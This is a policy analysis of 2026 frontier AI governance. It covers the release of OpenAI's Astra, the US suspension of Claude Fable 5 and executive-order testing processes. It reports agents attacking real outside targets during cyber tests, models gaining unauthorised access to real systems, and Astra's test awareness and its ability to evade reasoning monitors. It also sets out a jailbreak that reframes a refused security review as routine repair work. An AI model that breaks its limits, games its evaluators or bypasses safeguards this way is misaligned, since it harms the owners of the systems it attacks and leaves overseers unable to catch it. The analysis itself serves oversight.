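OpenAI slowed Astra's development and release in summer 2026 for its own reasons. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was separate from the hacking during AISI's tests that month. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back some larger training runs until 28 August. Earlier that month, it had announced that its preliminary evaluations could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability.

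OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra had reached this level. The company said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced cyber work. OpenAI attributed these decisions to its own evaluations and to lessons from the Hugging Face incident, and named neither institute.

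AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the institute had tested Astra before the public release. When the release began on 3 September, OpenAI included the results in the system card. In AISI's simulated cyber tests, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. AISI was still running experiments to find out how far this happened because the model treated the tests as possible simulations.

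AISI also examined *monitorability*, which is how reliably people or programs can detect a model's misbehaviour, for example by reading its *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before it acts). Astra could solve much harder problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out any reasoning, and had much more control over what it wrote. These abilities could help it evade a monitor. AISI had limited time and could not complete its monitorability tests of Astra as an agent. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

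OpenAI therefore released Astra with two of AISI's questions unanswered: how often the model would break its limits in real use, and whether a monitor would detect it. Leaving both unanswered is more serious than leaving one, because OpenAI relies mainly on training to make the model behave and uses monitoring as a backup.

OpenAI said it was confident in releasing Astra, even though monitorability had fallen, because its own tests showed that the model stayed within its restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 54,218 simulated tasks drawn from its employees' coding work, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by the older model. In another test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy, and a monitor with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack.

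This evidence makes the decision easier to defend, but it does not address AISI's finding about behavior in difficult cyber tests. Where OpenAI reports AISI's results, it does not say they changed the model, its safeguards or the release date.

The findings were also easy to miss. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published on launch day, disclosed the fall in monitorability but did not mention AISI or its results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting independent findings that made the model look less well behaved. Socket is a software-security vendor with a commercial interest in alarming readers about such attacks, but it described the system card's contents accurately.

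AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. Its headline attack rate was 29.2%, compared with 12% from the figures in the system card. AISI's further experiments may explain the difference. Customers who relied on the system card in the first weeks had only an early version of the result.

OpenAI would have met a duty to consult, since AISI tested the model before release. A duty to answer findings would also have required OpenAI to explain why its own conduct tests outweighed AISI's. If OpenAI had promised to wait for AISI's further work, the launch might have been delayed by about 25 days. That is a real drawback, but AISI's report would then have come out before customers had to decide how much freedom to give the model.

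### Other releases in 2026

The table compares Astra with other 2026 releases. Its last column covers only companies' public statements, so it may miss private influence.

| Model | Testing by AISI before release | Release | When findings became public | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | A few days, unfinished | 9 June | 9 June, from Anthropic | Went ahead while AISI was still testing |
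| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None | 1 September | No pre-release findings | Went ahead without AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, in limited time | From 3 September | 3 September, from OpenAI; 28 September, from AISI | OpenAI credited delays and limits to its own evidence |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly none | 22 September | No pre-release findings known | Went ahead, reportedly without AISI |
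| GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 to 13 November | About 17 November | 1 December, from AISI | Went ahead; OpenAI later cited stricter safeguards in the released version |

No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of a finding by AISI or CAISI. In two fairly clear cases, developers released models despite AISI's findings. Anthropic launched Fable 5 while AISI's testers were still making progress towards a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra while AISI was still investigating its attacks. The Astra case is weaker, because AISI's main result agreed with OpenAI's own view that the model was highly capable. Both companies disclosed the findings at launch, which allowed outsiders to criticise the decisions.

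The September releases show that an institute loses its influence when it lacks access to a model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published. Anthropic had already given American bodies access to Mythos 5.1, but had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. CAISI could have influenced any of these releases without the public knowing, because it has halted its public assessments.

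Some findings affect later testing more than the current product. AISI disclosed that models had targeted real people during its July evaluations. Anthropic responded by thanking the institute and calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. OpenAI said that developers and outside evaluators should update their standards for testing environments. In these statements, both companies treated the incident largely as a lesson about testing. AISI's own response included the simulation in which it tested Astra.

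### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Companies have reasons to exaggerate what the institutes achieved. They choose which fixes to describe, and both sides look good in an account of a company quickly fixing a flaw that a government found. The institutes have little incentive to correct any exaggeration, since their funding depends partly on showing results.

Even an accurate list of repairs can overstate an institute's effect, because the company might have found the same flaws without help. OpenAI's biological safeguards, for example, also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns. Suppose an institute reports 12 flaws and the company fixes them all. If the company's other testers would have found eight of them before any attacker did, the institute's work made a difference to only four.

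AISI's privileged access also makes the count harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for a malicious user to discover, because AISI could see how the safeguards worked and could not lose its account. The findings still matter, because attackers have more time than AISI does and a leak of the safeguards' design would give them some of the same advantages.

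Companies also have reasons to say too little. A developer that postponed a launch because a government tester found a serious flaw might prefer to tell customers that the product needed more work. It may worry that admitting the reason publicly would encourage legislators to make the testing compulsory. Security is a more legitimate reason for silence, because a detailed description of a fix can show attackers where to look for the next weakness.

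Institutes also get less credit for their findings as time passes. OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks against its new models, so an attack that AISI found in 2025 could expose a weakness in a later model before its release. Engineers would fix the weakness as part of their normal work, perhaps without remembering who found the attack. A company may also test more thoroughly because it expects AISI to look at the model later, in which case the institute has an effect without finding anything.

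These distortions work in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies can tell which is larger. To help outsiders judge, the institutes could record when they reported each serious finding, when the company fixed it, whether anyone retested the fix, and whether the people who approved the release had seen the finding. They could publish the dates and outcomes later without revealing how the attacks worked. For the ChatGPT agent flaws, the record would show a very fast repair and, going by what OpenAI has reported, no retest. For Astra, it would show whether OpenAI's leadership saw AISI's results before approving the launch, which is unclear from the system card.

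### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded* evaluators, meaning outsiders who work within it, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

Embedded evaluators could help with the shortage of time. Apollo Research, a private organisation that looks for deception by AI models, had three days to test Astra. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and the model often showed signs of knowing that it was being tested. An evaluator who worked inside the company for months could raise a problem while engineers could still change the model's training. By launch week, the realistic options are usually to adjust the safeguards,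 restrict access or delay the release.

It is unclear whether the embedded evaluators will include government testers, because the pledges refer to third parties and neither company appears to have named AISI or CAISI. Both institutes could qualify, since Anthropic already lists them as outside testers alongside METR, a private organisation. But Anthropic planned to work with METR on an independent review of three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

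In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei called for qualified third parties to run mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Under this scheme, private evaluators could do most of the testing, while the agency acted as adjudicator.

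A British official embedded at Anthropic or OpenAI would see new models early in their development. If the White House did ask both companies to keep their models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, it would probably also object to such a placement.

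## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to the model. Anthropic switched it off for everyone, and it stayed off for nearly three weeks. The order was binding and in effect rejected the developer's safety claim. It went much further than the White House's reported request in September that two companies keep their models from AISI.

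### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would launch Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But the security agencies were already uneasy about Anthropic's Mythos models, which share Fable 5's hacking ability. Anthropic offered these models to selected organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one addition, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

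Amazon's researchers began testing Fable 5 after its launch and found a way past its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

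On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the letter's text in News Times (2026), Anthropic would now need a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide" or to supply them to a foreign person anywhere.

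US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a *deemed export*. The order therefore covered foreign customers living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not bar American citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. the company had taken both models offline worldwide.

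### The law Commerce used

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to American chip companies about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

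*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

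Both grounds required Commerce to go beyond its earlier practice. It had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to the model's weights or source code, as controlled technology. Fable 5's users also never received the weights; they sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers back. Commerce had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department did not already have it.

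Commerce also skipped its usual consultation with other departments. Jeffrey Kessler heads its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, according to S&P Global (2026). His explanation answers only part of the objection. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, had asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. In their letter, they treat this process as a separate duty that comes with the first legal ground (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

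No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Commerce could therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next developer would not know whether it was lawful.

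### The government's case

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He did not describe the jailbreak or explain why the risk was unacceptable. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest official account a day later on X. He said that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

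Put together, the official statements and press reports amount to an argument in four steps:

1. The model underneath Fable 5 could give a hostile state's hackers serious help.
2. The safeguards are what keep that help from the public.
3. A trusted company got past the safeguards within days, so a hostile state could do the same.
4. Anthropic would neither repair the safeguards nor withdraw the model, so the government had to stop its distribution.

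Anthropic could hardly dispute the first two steps, since it had itself said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. It disputed the third step, and the two sides gave conflicting accounts of the fourth.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears that China would gain access to Mythos and could then copy it by *distillation* (training another model on its answers). The NSA's reported lobbying before the launch and the dispute over the South Korean company also suggest that such fears played a part. They would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well. That model had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to selected partners, so Amazon's method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards was no reason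 to withdraw it.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called the jailbreak narrow. The company said it had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Amazon's researchers had used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then used a manual process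 of several steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris said this was what defenders do every day and did not count as a bypass.

Her last point goes too far. Fable 5 refused a task and then did much of it when it was described differently, which is a bypass in the plain sense of the word. She had more support on the separate question of whether the bypass was dangerous. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to "Free Fable". They wrote that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had, and Anthropic had chosen to show it to her.

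On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had then tried the same tasks on less capable models. It said many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight of the weaker models it tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

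If these results are right, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not already get elsewhere. The comparison doesn't show what else the technique might let Fable 5 do. Suppose there are 100 difficult vulnerabilities, of which Opus 4.8 can find 10 and Mythos 5 can find 60. If Fable 5 finds 12 with the jailbreak, Anthropic is right and the technique is nearly useless to an attacker. If it finds 55, the safeguards have failed at their main purpose. Amazon's result is consistent with both possibilities, because weak and strong models perform similarly on easy flaws. Distinguishing between them would require testing the technique on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve, and neither side has published such a test.

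The dispute over the fourth step is about what happened in private calls. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, before the ultimatum, the company had no warning that the government saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials pressed for a shutdown on Friday without sharing their evidence. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the company had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. However, Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak before Friday, because Amazon had told it.

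### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic's most general objection was that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough to recall a model, nobody could release anything. This follows if the government's standard was "no jailbreaks", and according to press accounts in Herrera and Nolan, officials did want guardrails that nobody could bypass.

An administration official gave Axios a narrower standard. The official said other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos, but any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On this view, a jailbreak matters only if the underlying model is dangerous enough, so older and weaker models could stay on sale despite their jailbreaks.

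The government probably did not apply even this standard evenly. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. GPT-5.5 had scored about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level cyber puzzles that spring, yet the government issued no such order against OpenAI. Mythos 5 was stronger than Mythos Preview, so the official's distinction may still hold, but nobody outside government can check it without a published threshold. As other developers reach the level of Mythos 5, the narrower standard will cover more new releases, and Anthropic's objection will apply again.

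Some critics suspected a political motive. The administration had fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models and had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about whether the decision was based on objective security concerns. But officials were evidently worried about more than one company. On 26 June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, although the government had requested this rather than ordered it, as it had with Anthropic.

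### What each side made public

Outsiders have had to judge the dispute largely from leaks and from the parties' own descriptions.

| Source | What became public | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Lutnick's post on approving Fable 5, Kessler's testimony, and parts of letters that reporters obtained | Any technical assessment behind the order |
| White House | Sacks's account on X and remarks by unnamed officials | The evidence they relied on |
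| Amazon | A statement that governments often ask its advice on security | Its researchers' report |
| Anthropic | Its two posts, with the names of the weaker models it tested | The report and the detailed results of its own tests |
| Moussouris | A description of the report's methods | The report |
| CAISI | No known statement of its own on Fable 5 | What it tested, when, and by what standard |

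Anthropic disclosed the most, and other researchers could test its claim about weaker models if they had Amazon's examples. The government did not publicly explain why that claim was wrong or irrelevant. It may have had classified evidence, such as evidence that Chinese hackers had tried to use the model, but it did not publicly say so.

### CAISI's part before the order

Lutnick signed the order, and CAISI, which is part of his department, would have been the natural place to check Amazon's report. In July a member of the House committee pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis. Kessler replied that assessment was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global. He also denied that the order was based on a phone call and said that officials had weighed the dangers of letting the model spread.

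Kessler's reported answers establish that CAISI has the job of assessing models, but not that it evaluated Fable 5, assessed this jailbreak before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, or advised Lutnick to act. Officials had roughly a day between Jassy's call and the letter, which is enough time to reproduce a simple technique but not to study it thoroughly. CAISI may already have known the safeguards, since Anthropic says it had worked with the US government on attacking them before the launch. The four House members asked Commerce which agencies, contractors or outside evaluators had prepared the technical evaluations behind the order, but the answer does not appear to be in any published account.

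AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak before the launch, and Anthropic disclosed this on 9 June. The US government did not issue an order then, but acted when the head of a large company took a narrower finding to the Treasury Secretary.

### How the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The Commerce Department led the technical talks, which also included the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the NSA, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse. By Thursday Politico was reporting work on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks.

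Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. He removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also kept the right to change the list at any time and to reconsider the controls if circumstances changed.

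Mythos 5 returned while Fable 5 remained suspended, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, because Commerce was judging the risk of diversion. It could manage that risk for Mythos 5 by choosing who received the model. Fable 5 was for the general public, so the government had to be satisfied with the safeguards themselves.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Lutnick's post that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests that he believed the release was his to permit, but no American law requires a developer to get such permission before releasing a model.

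### The new classifier and CAISI's retest

To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases Fable 5 may still answer, but too vaguely to help an attacker. The company did not publish a rate for variations on that technique, which a determined attacker would try next.

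The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small increase could interrupt many ordinary tasks because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. If users sent a million coding requests a day and 100 of them used Amazon's technique for an attack, the classifier would stop about 99 of the attacks. If it also wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, it would interrupt about 5,000 ordinary tasks. After the model's return, Moussouris objected that such guardrails block defenders while the bugs remain in the software for adversaries to find.

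Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave attackers little, the repair may do very little to hinder them, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse the request. The repair is much more useful if the government was right and the technique would also have worked on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find.

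CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after this change, and Anthropic says they agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". The law firm Spencer Fane repeats the phrase as CAISI's finding but appears to have taken it from Anthropic's post. CAISI does not seem to have published the judgement. The only known source is therefore Anthropic, whose safeguards were being tested and which had an incentive to describe the result favourably.

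Even if the quotation is accurate, it leaves out how long CAISI tested, how many attacks it tried, and whether any worked. Safeguards can be extraordinarily strong compared with those of other models and still be too weak for a model this capable. The quotation also seems to cover both the old safeguards and the new ones. If CAISI's staff thought the old ones were that strong, their view is hard to reconcile with their department's decision to take the model away from every foreign user. CAISI could clear this up by publishing a one-page summary that omits the details of the attacks.

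### A scale for jailbreaks

The company also proposed a way of rating jailbreaks, so that developers and governments would have a shared basis for arguing about each one. The table applies the draft's four criteria to Amazon's finding, as far as the public evidence allows.

| Criterion | The score is high when | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools offer | Low on the flaws in the report; unknown on harder ones |
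| Breadth | One technique works for many different offensive tasks | Several vulnerabilities, but only one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | The jailbreak works within a try or two, with little skill | Simple to ask, with several manual steps afterwards |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | High from 15 June, when the press described it |

The scale would have helped clarify the June dispute because it separates how easy a jailbreak is from how much it gives an attacker. Sacks stressed that the safeguards had failed, while Anthropic stressed how little the jailbreak had produced, and both could have been right.

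CNAS proposed four similar axes on 26 June. One of them, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task. Anthropic's criteria do not measure this directly, although an agent that can finish an attack is far more dangerous than a chatbot that answers one question about it.

The first criterion, capability gain, also depends on a baseline that changes. A jailbreak scores low if other available tools can do the same thing, so its score falls whenever a competitor releases a strong model with weak safeguards. Two careless developers could each cite the other's product as proof that jailbreaks of its own model did no harm. But a fixed baseline would eventually force developers to block help that anyone could get from a free model.

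Anthropic had not said how the four scores combine, or what total should lead a developer to withdraw a model. It promised to start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak belonged to the most severe class, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also announced a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a new programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Under the public description, the developer decides how severe a jailbreak is, a judgement that the government had refused to accept on 12 June.

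### What Anthropic promised

In his letter of 30 June Lutnick listed three undertakings by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic set out its own version the same day, under four headings:

- **Access before release.** For models that push the frontier forward in areas relevant to national security, designated government partners get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
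- **Information.** Anthropic tells the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares new safeguards so that officials can test them. The government also sees its threat reports before publication.
- **Joint research.** Anthropic sets up dedicated teams for shared priorities and gives government testers a significant amount of computing power.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic works with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

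Access to safeguards as well as models helps the testers, and so does the computing power, because CAISI has a small budget. But Anthropic did not say how many days of access it would give, and it did not promise to wait for the results. It also did not reserve the access for CAISI, so the NSA or another agency could get it instead.

These promises are formally voluntary, but Anthropic negotiated them while its best product was off the market and after it had filed to list its shares. In the earlier bargaining example, a developer shared far more of its models when refusing access carried a penalty. The June suspension showed every American developer what such a penalty could look like. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the president's June executive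 order. The think tank CEPA concluded that the export controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight.

### A binding decision without a published standard

Lutnick's Commerce Department meets two of the three tests of an adjudicator. It judged whether Fable 5 was safe enough for general release, and its judgement bound the developer. It is less clear that Commerce could demand evidence, but the licence requirement gave Anthropic little choice about supplying it. CAISI tested the repaired safeguards, but Lutnick decided whether to lift the suspension, so CAISI was at most an adviser on that decision. Its role in the original decision to suspend the model is unknown.

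Commerce did not publish a standard. The four House members asked what would persuade the department to lift the order, who would decide, and whether it had held other models to the same standard. Anthropic had no way to look up the answers before its launch, and OpenAI could not have learned from the case how strong its own safeguards had to be. The outcome does not show whether the classifier, the promises, CAISI's tests, or some combination of the three satisfied the government.

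There is a serious defence of acting this way. If a hostile intelligence service can get past a model's safeguards, it could use the days that officials spend on notices and hearings to collect vulnerabilities or copy the model by distillation, and the government could not undo either. A mistaken shutdown is mostly reversible, and this one lasted 19 days. Other attackers might also learn the technique if the government published its evidence. Officials who could not tell on 12 June whether the jailbreak was minor had some reason to assume the worst, particularly if they believed that Anthropic was refusing to take it seriously.

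This justifies a fast decision, but not everything that Commerce left out. The department could have published a standard months earlier without slowing down any emergency response. It could have given Anthropic the evidence in confidence on the day of the order, and explained itself to Congress in a classified session, which the House members had offered to attend. An emergency order could also carry an expiry date, so that officials have to justify renewing it, but Lutnick's applied "until further notice". The shutdown also had security drawbacks, because defenders lost Fable 5 and Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, while attackers could keep using other models.

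Some checking was possible in the time available. By the night of the order, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 could match the results in the report. A government laboratory with the same report could have run that comparison during the hours officials spent on the phone, then tried the technique on harder problems. CNAS recommended that CAISI and the NSA set up a standing process in which their staff would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models across the industry, rate its severity and coordinate with the rest of government. Other officials would still decide whether to restrict a model.

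## How findings reach decisions in the United States government

In June 2026 there was no fixed process for getting CAISI's findings to the officials who could restrict a model. CAISI staff had several ways to pass on what they learned, but nobody was required to act on it. That summer the White House created a new route through the security agencies and stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

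### The route before June 2026

A finding could go from CAISI to the director of NIST and then to the Commerce Secretary, whose department also administers export controls. Findings could also spread through CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, because specialists from other agencies could join the tests and tell their own departments what they saw.

CAISI could also publish its assessments, and the assessments it published let Congress, customers and other agencies see what a model could do without waiting for a senior official to tell them. But it had no duty to publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

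No published rule appears to have specified which findings CAISI had to send to the Secretary, or what he had to do with them. CAISI was therefore a reviewer that could act as an adviser when senior officials wanted its advice.

### What section 3 of the order sets up

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May. He postponed it, saying he did not want to impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the postponed draft gave the government 90 days of access to a new model, and that an early version would have made the process mandatory.

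He signed a milder version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it is about defending government networks. Section 3 covers new models and gave officials 60 days to set up the process in the table. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks.

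| Step | Who is responsible | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with White House officials and NIST | Where the threshold lies |
| Decide whether a particular model is covered | The director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Department of War as appropriate | How a developer could contest the decision |
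| Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days | The developer, voluntarily | What happens if officials find a problem |
| Choose "trusted partners" that get the model early | The developer and the government together | Who qualifies |
| Release the model to the public | The developer | How long the partners have it first |

The NSA director's decision concerns only a model's cybersecurity capabilities. A model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The director does not decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, and Section 3 has no step in which anyone else accepts or rejects claims about them. Designating Fable 5 would only have established that the underlying model was dangerous without safeguards, which nobody disputed.

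The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October, the government could get it as early as 1 September. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still meet the order's terms.

Just Security notes that the order does not expressly state the purpose of the access, although press coverage suggests that officials would use it to find and fix vulnerabilities before the public release. If so, early access could be useful even if nobody judged the model, because government engineers could patch weaknesses in their own systems before attackers got the same tool. Testing a developer's safety claim is a different task that would also require a standard for the safeguards.

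Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under section 3. Another clause preserves the authority other laws give government departments, and ten days later the Commerce Department relied on export-control law to suspend Fable 5. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue officials who treated the voluntary process as compulsory.

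The order does not mention CAISI. Under it, the Commerce Secretary is consulted, through the director of NIST, on the design of the benchmarks and the framework, but neither official is on the list of people the NSA's director consults about a particular model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought it notable that the final decision belonged to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST. Officials may coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so the NSA could ask CAISI's staff to run tests, but it doesn't have to.

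### A framework that only participants can read

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported the next day that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. This may mean the details of the final version.

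Officials briefed selected companies that day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with participating companies. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified but does not classify the framework. The official defended the decision by saying that the government need not broadcast everything unclassified.

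The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know. There is no sign that the White House has released it since.

A few details of the secret framework have leaked. It says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models that have already been released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If they were right, it may contain few surprises for the large developers, which were already working with government testers.

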